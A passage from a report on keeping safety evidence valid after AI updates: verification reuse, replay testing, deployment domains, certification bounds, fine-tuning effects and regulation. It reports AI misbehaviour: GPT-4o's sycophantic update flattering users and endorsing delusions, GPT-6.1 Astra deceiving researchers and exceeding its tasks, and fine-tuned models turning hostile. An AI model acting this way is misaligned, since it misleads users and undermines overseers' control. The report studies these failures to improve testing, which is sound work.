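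This saves time because estimating a disagreement rate near zero takes fewer samples than estimating a vote share of 70%. In the best case, the method cut the time for 500 small images from 2.91 hours to 0.71, a 4.1-fold speed-up. The gain was often much smaller with larger photographs, and after heavy pruning, which deletes a network's smallest weights, the method was sometimes slower than starting again. It also has no advantage when p is close to 1, so the algorithm then returns to fresh sampling. The earlier calculation with 6,000 paired inputs had the same limit. This kind of reuse therefore helps least with safety certificates, because they concern systems that almost always succeed.

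Later work has brought modest gains. The tool in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first searches the parts of the old tree most likely to contain a failure. It finds failures sooner than IVAN, but it is no faster when the new version is safe.

Two papers from 2026 describe ways to reuse work between different questions about one network, so they offer little help after retraining. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, save combinations of active and inactive neurons that the verifier has proved impossible. These stay impossible if the next question concerns a smaller set of inputs. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied stored ranges that can settle many similar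 questions at once. They found that a fixed policy for reusing these ranges slowed some verifications by up to 14%. Their own tool avoids most of that slowdown by first estimating whether reuse will save time.

| Method | When the old work is reusable | Measured gain | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Yan, larger domain | New inputs stay inside the old ranges after the first layers | 0.16% to 5.27% of the original time | Last layers of a model car's network |
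| Cheng and Yan, new weights | Each new layer stays inside the old ranges | 4.19% to 37.52% of the original time | The same |
| Ugare and colleagues, search trees | Same architecture, similar weights | 2.4 and 3.8 times as fast on average | 300 to 9,508 neurons |
| Ugare and colleagues, smoothing | The versions seldom disagree on noisy copies | Up to 4.1 times as fast, sometimes slower | Image networks with up to 110 layers |
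| Zhang and colleagues | Same architecture, similar weights | Faster than IVAN mainly when a failure exists | 15 pruned or rounded image networks |
| Elsaleh and colleagues | Same weights, smaller set of inputs | Up to 1.92 times as fast | 512 neurons in the digit test |
| Das and colleagues | Same weights, values inside a stored range | 1.13 times as fast as earlier reuse, on average | 1,400 to 8,448 neurons |

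### From one image to a whole domain

Most of these proofs cover only one image and tiny variations of it. In one of IVAN's tests, each colour value could change by at most 2 steps out of 255. Dusk, rain or a slight turn of the camera would change many pixels by far more. Thousands of such proofs would still leave out almost all the images a camera could take on a city's streets, including most images of the same street an hour later.

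Even the small neighbourhoods are hard to verify. Elsaleh and colleagues tried to find the largest safe neighbourhood for each of 1,000 handwritten digits, using a network with 512 neurons. The verifier finished 160 of them in the time allowed, or 185 when it reused earlier work. Verifying a whole domain would also require a mathematical description of every image that shows roadworks, which nobody has.

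Collision-avoidance networks are an exception. Their inputs are a few numbers, such as distances, angles and speeds, so a proof can cover the same input ranges as a written domain. When the researchers rounded these networks' weights to 16 bits, IVAN cut the total time to redo the harder proofs from 305 seconds to 32. A developer could plausibly redo the proof for such a small network with every release. Proofs about a car's camera network can at best support a few narrow claims in the safety case.

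### Choosing which tests to repeat

A car company can't repeat every simulation, track test and road test for each release, so it tries to repeat only those the change could affect. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 requires an impact analysis before a change. Engineers identify what the change affects and may skip other safety work if they can justify it. For *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022) interviewed eight practitioners, including developers, managers and a verification engineer. They concluded that these analyses take so much time that companies may save up several changes for one analysis. Even a small change to a feature's speed range can mean revising its hazard analysis, which takes weeks to months.

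An impact analysis depends on good records. Nouri and colleagues note in a later review that engineers have to be able to trace each requirement from the whole vehicle down to individual components. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), which concerns the joint design of hardware and software for AI, states that an old proof remains valid if the record of dependencies is complete and has no circular dependencies, and if engineers recheck everything that depends directly or indirectly on the change.

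In the case of the school-bus fault, an engineer following this rule would have traced the dependencies from the new prediction software to the features for priority vehicles and retested those features around buses. But nearly every driving decision depends on predictions about other road users, so the rule would also have required repeating most of the other tests.

Replaying recorded drives makes such broad retesting practical. Engineers feed the sensor data from old trips to the new version and compare its decisions with the old version's, which gives them a paired test on real traffic. If the August release drove on too early at 1 in 100 stopped school buses, replaying 300 independent recordings of such stops would have had a 95% chance of revealing at least one case. Replay would also have separated the effect of the software from that of the school year, because both versions would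 have been tested on the same buses.

A recording of the old version is reliable evidence about the new one only until the two act differently. This hardly matters when the test is whether the car waits for a stopped school bus, because moving off too early is itself the failure. But if the new version brakes harder than the old one, the recording can't show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. A simulator must then supply that driver's reaction, and the result depends on how realistic the reaction is. Engineers also need rules for which differences count, because the two versions will choose slightly different paths on almost every trip.

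Recorded drives cover only the places where the old version drove and the situations it got into, so they can't serve as evidence for expanding into a new suburb. If engineers used a recording to train the new version, a good result on that recording proves little, so they need to keep some recordings out of training.

### Does a retrained network have an unaffected part?

The main objection to selecting tests by impact is that retraining can change a network's response to any input. A programmer who edits one function can often show that the rest of the program never calls it. Ugare and colleagues point out that most updates to a network instead change weights throughout one or more layers. Retraining a detector to recognize cones may cause it to start missing cyclists at dusk, which no dependency record would have predicted.

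After a network is retrained, developers can't rely on old tests of it or of anything that uses its output. Old test results remain valid for parts that receive nothing from the network, such as the brakes' hydraulics. Developers can also preserve some evidence by freezing the early layers, as Cheng and Yan did, so that tests of what those layers produce still apply. But the later layers can use the same information differently, so the final output needs new tests.

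For the network itself, it is better to choose which tests to repeat by comparing how the old and new versions behave than by predicting what the change should affect. The developer can run both versions on every stored input, which needs only computing time, and then focus track tests and human labelling on the conditions where their outputs differ. The developer should also repeat a random sample of the expensive tests that this selection left out. If 1% of those would now fail, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

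The old inputs, labels and scenarios therefore keep most of their value after an update, but the old scores do not. A company that stored only its pass rates would have to collect its tests again, while one that stored every input and both versions' answers could start comparing the versions the same day.

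## Operating domains for language models that are updated and fine-tuned

Map boundaries and rain gauges cannot limit what people type into a language model. The model accepts any text, so its operating domain has to come from the way a company deploys it. Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an assistant on a general model to answer customers' questions about medicines sold without a prescription. Its domain might look like this:

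| Attribute | Limit | How the system can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Questions about non-prescription medicines | A second model classifies each question |
| Users | Adults | The age on the customer's account |
| Language | English and Spanish | Language-detection software |
| Connected tools | A search of the chain's own leaflets | The software connects nothing else |
| Conversation length | Up to 20 turns | A counter |
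| Safeguards | An instruction to send emergencies to a doctor, and a filter on answers | The assistant does not start without them |

The software can enforce the last three lines exactly. Nothing measures the topic of a question directly, so a model has to classify it, and that model will make mistakes. The customer's stated age may also be false.

A language model's answers depend on its tools and safeguards as well as its weights. The version v in its certificate therefore has to specify the whole configuration, meaning the weights, the standing instructions, the tools and the filters.

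### Test results belong to a configuration

This point was central to a dispute about election answers in the autumn of 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had asked seven AI products common voter questions. Its founder, Gardner (2026), reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. For Anthropic's Claude, the figure was one in three.

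In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic responded to a nonprofit's test of Claude by saying that some safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used the API, which lets other companies' software send prompts straight to the model. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the inactive safeguards explain little of the error rate, but the test should have kept the two sets of results separate from the start.

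The two routes probably differ in web search, since developers decide whether to connect it. In tests with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Anthropic found that its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web 92% and 95% of the time, respectively. An answer based only on a model's training cannot reflect a deadline that changed afterward.

The products gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English, a difference that testing only in English would not have shown.

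The topics users asked about also shifted quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in a one-week sample were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a share of more than 5% on Election Day. If a chatbot got a third of election questions wrong and 2% of everything else, a rise from 0.51% to 5% would increase its overall error rate from about 2.2% to 3.6% with no change to the model.

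*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is the best controlled comparison of API and chat access. The researchers sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, five times each through the API and the chat interface. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on average in the chat interface. For a model that fails on 5% of the items through its API, a gap of that size would raise the failure rate by about two thirds.

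Some gaps were much larger. On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the chat interface than through the API. The systems also ranked differently, with an average correlation of only 0.52 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. When the team added what has leaked of the companies' standing instructions to the API prompts, the average difference in accuracy barely narrowed.

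Companies do not reveal exactly which model answers through the API and which through the chat interface, so part of the gap between the two may come from different weights. The cause hardly matters for a certificate, because people who use the chat interface get whatever system runs behind it, and API tests are at best indirect evidence about that system.

Conversation length can also reverse a result. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often overall. But 4o did so most around the fourth turn and less and less afterwards, while 5 did so more as the conversation went on. A five-turn test would have favoured 4o, although later referrals are probably more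 useful to someone who is getting worse.

The API and the chat interface also differed here. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in the chat interface, whereas ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with another project's August run of the same prompts through an API endpoint with the same name. Harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour in August, and the ratio was roughly the reverse in October. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each model and route, but a shift this large makes an August test nearly useless as evidence about the October system.

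### A provable limit on off-topic answers

For narrow assistants like the pharmacy's, *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical guarantee that limits the probability of any particular off-topic answer, whatever the user types.

Let L(y | x) be the probability that a language model L responds to the prompt x with the text y. The company defines a set F of forbidden answers, such as a fluent plan for tax fraud from a health chatbot. The company can leave meaningless strings out of F because they do no harm. The system is certified at level ε if L(y | x) ≤ ε for every answer y in F and every possible prompt x, including prompts that an attacker has designed to defeat the system.

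The method, called VALID, adds a second and much smaller model, the guide G, which has learned only from text inside the domain. G gives every answer a probability G(y) without seeing the prompt, so an attacker's wording cannot influence it directly. The system then works as follows:

1. L proposes an answer y, which is N tokens (word fragments) long.
2. The system calculates log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) and accepts the answer if the result is at most k × N, where k is a threshold that the company chooses.
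3. If the system rejects the answer, L tries again, up to T times in total. After that the system declines to answer.

For the combined system M, this gives the bound

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The proof is that an answer can pass step 2 only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and L has at most T chances to propose it.

Suppose k is 2, so L may give each token, on average, up to four times the probability that G gives it. For an answer inside the domain, L might give each token a probability of 0.1 and G a probability of 0.05, so the ratio is 2 and the answer passes. For an off-topic answer, L might also give each token 0.1 but G only 0.01, so the ratio is 10 and the system rejects the answer. If that answer is ten tokens long and T is 1, no prompt can raise the probability that the system returns it above (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion. An attacker who makes L more likely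 to give the answer also raises the ratio, so the system still rejects it.

Emde and colleagues tested this on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The medical system combined Llama-3-8B with a 184-million-parameter guide model. When the threshold was set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of the texts inside each domain, 95% of the off-topic texts had a bound below 1 in 10 billion in all three domains. At its best threshold, the medical system rejected 99% of the off-topic answers and 1% of the medical ones.

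A stricter guarantee reduces the number of correct answers. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the model alone scored 73.4%. When an answer counted as correct only if the model got it right and the filter would have accepted the right answer, the score fell to 66.7% at ε = 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% at the stricter ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies to one exact text, but people can word the same forbidden advice in millions of ways. To limit the chance that the model produces any of these wordings, the company would have to add up the bounds for all of them, which Emde and colleagues accept is impractical. A million wordings with a bound of 10⁻⁵ each would give a total of 10, which is uninformative because a probability is never more than 1.

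They suggest, for example, that a company that gets 10 requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year should choose an ε of about 10⁻⁹. That service gets about 315 million requests a year, so this ε meets the target for one exact text. To meet it for a thousand forbidden texts together, ε has to be a thousand times smaller. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the bound would permit the same forbidden text up to about 3,200 times a year.

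Nobody can list all of F either, so the team checked the certificate only against a finite sample of off-topic texts. A fluent text outside the sample still has its own bound, but that bound may be looser than ε.

The bound's most serious omission is that it does not cover errors inside the domain. The medical model got 26.6% of its questions wrong without the filter, and the bound does not address those errors. "Take this with food" and "never take this with food" are both medical sentences, and a small guide model may assign them about the same probability. The guide also does not see the prompt, so it cannot tell whether an answer fits the question. In one of the paper's examples, "Once a year" is a good answer about tax returns and a terrible one about showers, but a tax chatbot's guide would score it the same in both cases.

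A wrong dose from the pharmacy assistant is far more dangerous than an off-topic poem. Domain certification could support the claim that the assistant stays on topic, but showing that its advice is right would need separate tests.

The bound does have one great advantage over most evidence in a safety case, because L does not appear on its right-hand side. The provider can retrain L completely, and the bound still holds as long as the company keeps the same G, k and T. Only the share of good answers that the filter rejects needs new measurements. (The method needs L's probability for each token, and some providers of closed models do not supply it.)

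### How harmless fine-tuning changes tested behaviour

Many companies adapt a general model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. The pharmacy chain might use 15,000 past questions with its pharmacists' answers. None of these examples would be harmful, so the chain might assume that the provider's safety tests still apply.

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model less safe. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and its rate of harmful responses to dangerous requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it gave hostile or otherwise misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set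 of questions unrelated to code.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless, general data sets and tested them on 440 requests that a safe model should refuse. Every combination of model and data set helped with substantially more of the requests after fine-tuning. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed, the number that fixes the order of the examples and other chance details of training. Two runs with the same model, data and settings but different seeds produced models that helped with 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests.

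A year later, a study from the same research council found more mixed results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on tasks such as school mathematics and reading comprehension. Safety usually fell in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than before. The two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as before, and the one with 4 billion was safer.

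The tasks may explain part of the difference, since Fraser and colleagues used general instructions, and their models did not recover with further training. Safety is also hard to measure. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for help with crimes. The automatic judge labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a one-letter reply is useless rather than harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that a judge of harmful content and a judge of refusals could lead to different conclusions about the same models.

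Medical training also has varied effects on safety. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested medical safety in multi-turn Japanese conversations. The general model Qwen3-8B scored 5.60, while a medical version of it scored 4.50. The 32-billion-parameter model started higher, at 6.40, and its score fell further. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety consistently improved in one family of medical models, UltraMedical, and declined in three others. A hospital therefore has no reason to expect a model to be safer because it has had medical training.

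*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several earlier explanations for why fine-tuning on arithmetic can weaken a model's refusals. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, it may depend on a small share of the weights, or its effects may fade quickly because the model reverts to what it learned from the far larger body of earlier training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety as ordinary forgetting and adapts methods that help networks keep old skills while they learn new ones.

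Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own answers to the same questions instead of on answers written by people. With the rest of the procedure unchanged, the model became only slightly more harmful, which fits the idea of forgetting. New content seems to cause most of the increase in harm, which is a problem because the purpose of fine-tuning is to add new content.

The pharmacy chain should therefore rerun the provider's safety tests on its fine-tuned model, with its own instructions, tools and filters in place. Refusals that turn into harmful answers are negative flips, so comparing both versions on the same requests will find them with the least effort. Someone also has to read a sample of the answers to check that they still make sense. Because the random seed affects the outcome of training, the results apply only to the weights the chain tested, and it has to repeat the tests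 if it runs the same training again.

### Two OpenAI updates

A company's model can change even if the company never fine-tunes it, because the provider updates it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. That night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, which reduced the harm without changing its weights, and on Monday it began to restore the old version.

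The update looked good on the standard evaluations, and a small group of users who compared it with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

User ratings were a particularly poor guide to sycophancy, since people tend to like agreement. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. Each change in the update had looked beneficial separately, but tests of the separate changes could not show their combined effect. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

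A flawed update to ChatGPT can harm many people even if it rarely causes harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the GPT‑4o update had seriously harmed one user in 100,000, that would have been 5,000 people a week, and a trial with 10,000 users would have had about a one in ten chance of including at least one of them.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave has a section against sycophancy. No release test, however, checked whether the model followed it. OpenAI also noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so sycophancy, which had once mattered little, had become dangerous.

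After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to stop a release. It apparently did so in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of its safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

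GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to improve on GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, especially at working without human help. Good results for the older model were no evidence that a more independent successor would stay within its task. OpenAI found the problem before release this time, perhaps because it was looking for it. The GPT-4o update shows how easily testing can miss a behaviour that the release criteria don't cover.

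### When company safety frameworks require new tests

The largest AI companies have published frameworks for the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. These frameworks also specify when the company must reassess a model.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model that the company plans to release, as well as smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also requires OpenAI to reassess a model if a change in deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune the model or releasing its weights, means that the old reports no longer reasonably apply.

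The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires an assessment before the first external release of a frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

Earlier editions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. The 2026 edition replaces these triggers with risk reports every three to six months and a published discussion whenever the company releases a significantly more capable model. A fixed schedule prevents a series of small updates from postponing the next review forever.

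Most of these triggers depend on capability, and the sycophantic GPT-4o would probably not have met any of them, because it was no better at anything dangerous. Its sycophancy was a matter for ordinary release testing, where OpenAI has since added checks for it. The frameworks also do little about a customer's fine-tuning. A provider may review the risks when it first offers fine-tuning, but it does not assess the pharmacy's model, so the pharmacy has to do that itself.

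### When European rules treat a modifier as the provider

The EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. These are separate from the rules on substantial modification of high-risk systems. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

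If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of a standard one. The standard figure is 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, the most capable class, and 10²³ for other general-purpose models, so the threshold for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it must document its own training and data but not the original developer's. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also has the heavier duties for that class, including risk assessment.

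Ordinary fine-tuning rarely comes near this threshold. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, five passes through 15,000 short examples use roughly a millionth of the computing power of the original training. The threshold is more than 300,000 times that amount. Yet the experiments on harmless fine-tuning used about this much data and in some cases removed much of a model's tendency to refuse.

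Computing power is easy to measure and is a reasonable way to decide who should write documentation for regulators, but it is a poor guide to whether old safety tests still apply. The pharmacy's fine-tuned assistant could be unsafe even though the pharmacy is not a provider of a general-purpose model under the guidelines.

Original providers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice must update the safety reports for their systemic-risk models if something materially undermines the reports' conclusions. Further training, new tools and new patterns of use can all do this. Providers must also review the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

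### Does a general model have a domain worth certifying?

There is a strong case that it does not. People ask a general chatbot for recipes, legal advice, computer code and comfort, often in the same conversation. A failure bound for all these uses would average over tasks that have little in common, and the mix can change within weeks, as it did before the midterms. Failure also means something different for a poem than for a dose of medicine. A list of permitted uses does not help much, because it leaves out most of what users will do. In terms of the shuttle example, the provider is running in permissive mode with an almost empty domain file.

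The usual reply is that each deployment can have a domain even if the model has none. The pharmacy's assistant has a purpose, a known group of users, two languages and one tool. Its pharmacists can identify wrong answers, and the chain can record how often customers ask about each medicine. If the assistant gave no dangerous answers to 3,000 independent questions drawn from real use, the rule of three would support the kind of claim certificates were designed for, an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of dangerous answers in that configuration.

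The reply is right about the pharmacy, but it does not cover general chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people use directly. The provider of such a chatbot is also its deployer. It can still make narrower claims, such as a limit on wrong answers to English questions about voting dates when web search is on. Such claims would leave most conversations uncovered, but the provider could start with those where mistakes do the most harm. An overall safety score for the model would be less useful, because nobody could tell which uses it described.

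A deployment's certificate also depends on the provider's cooperation. Some of the model names in the study by Wang and colleagues include a date, such as March 5, 2026, which is meant to identify one fixed version. Others end in "latest" and can refer to a new model without notice. The pharmacy chain should use a dated version, run a stored set of questions against it every night and compare the answers with the approved ones. If an unannounced change spoils 2% of the answers, a set of 150 independent questions has about a 95% chance of including at least one spoiled answer. The provider will eventually retire the dated version, so the chain should start testing the replacement while the old one is still available.
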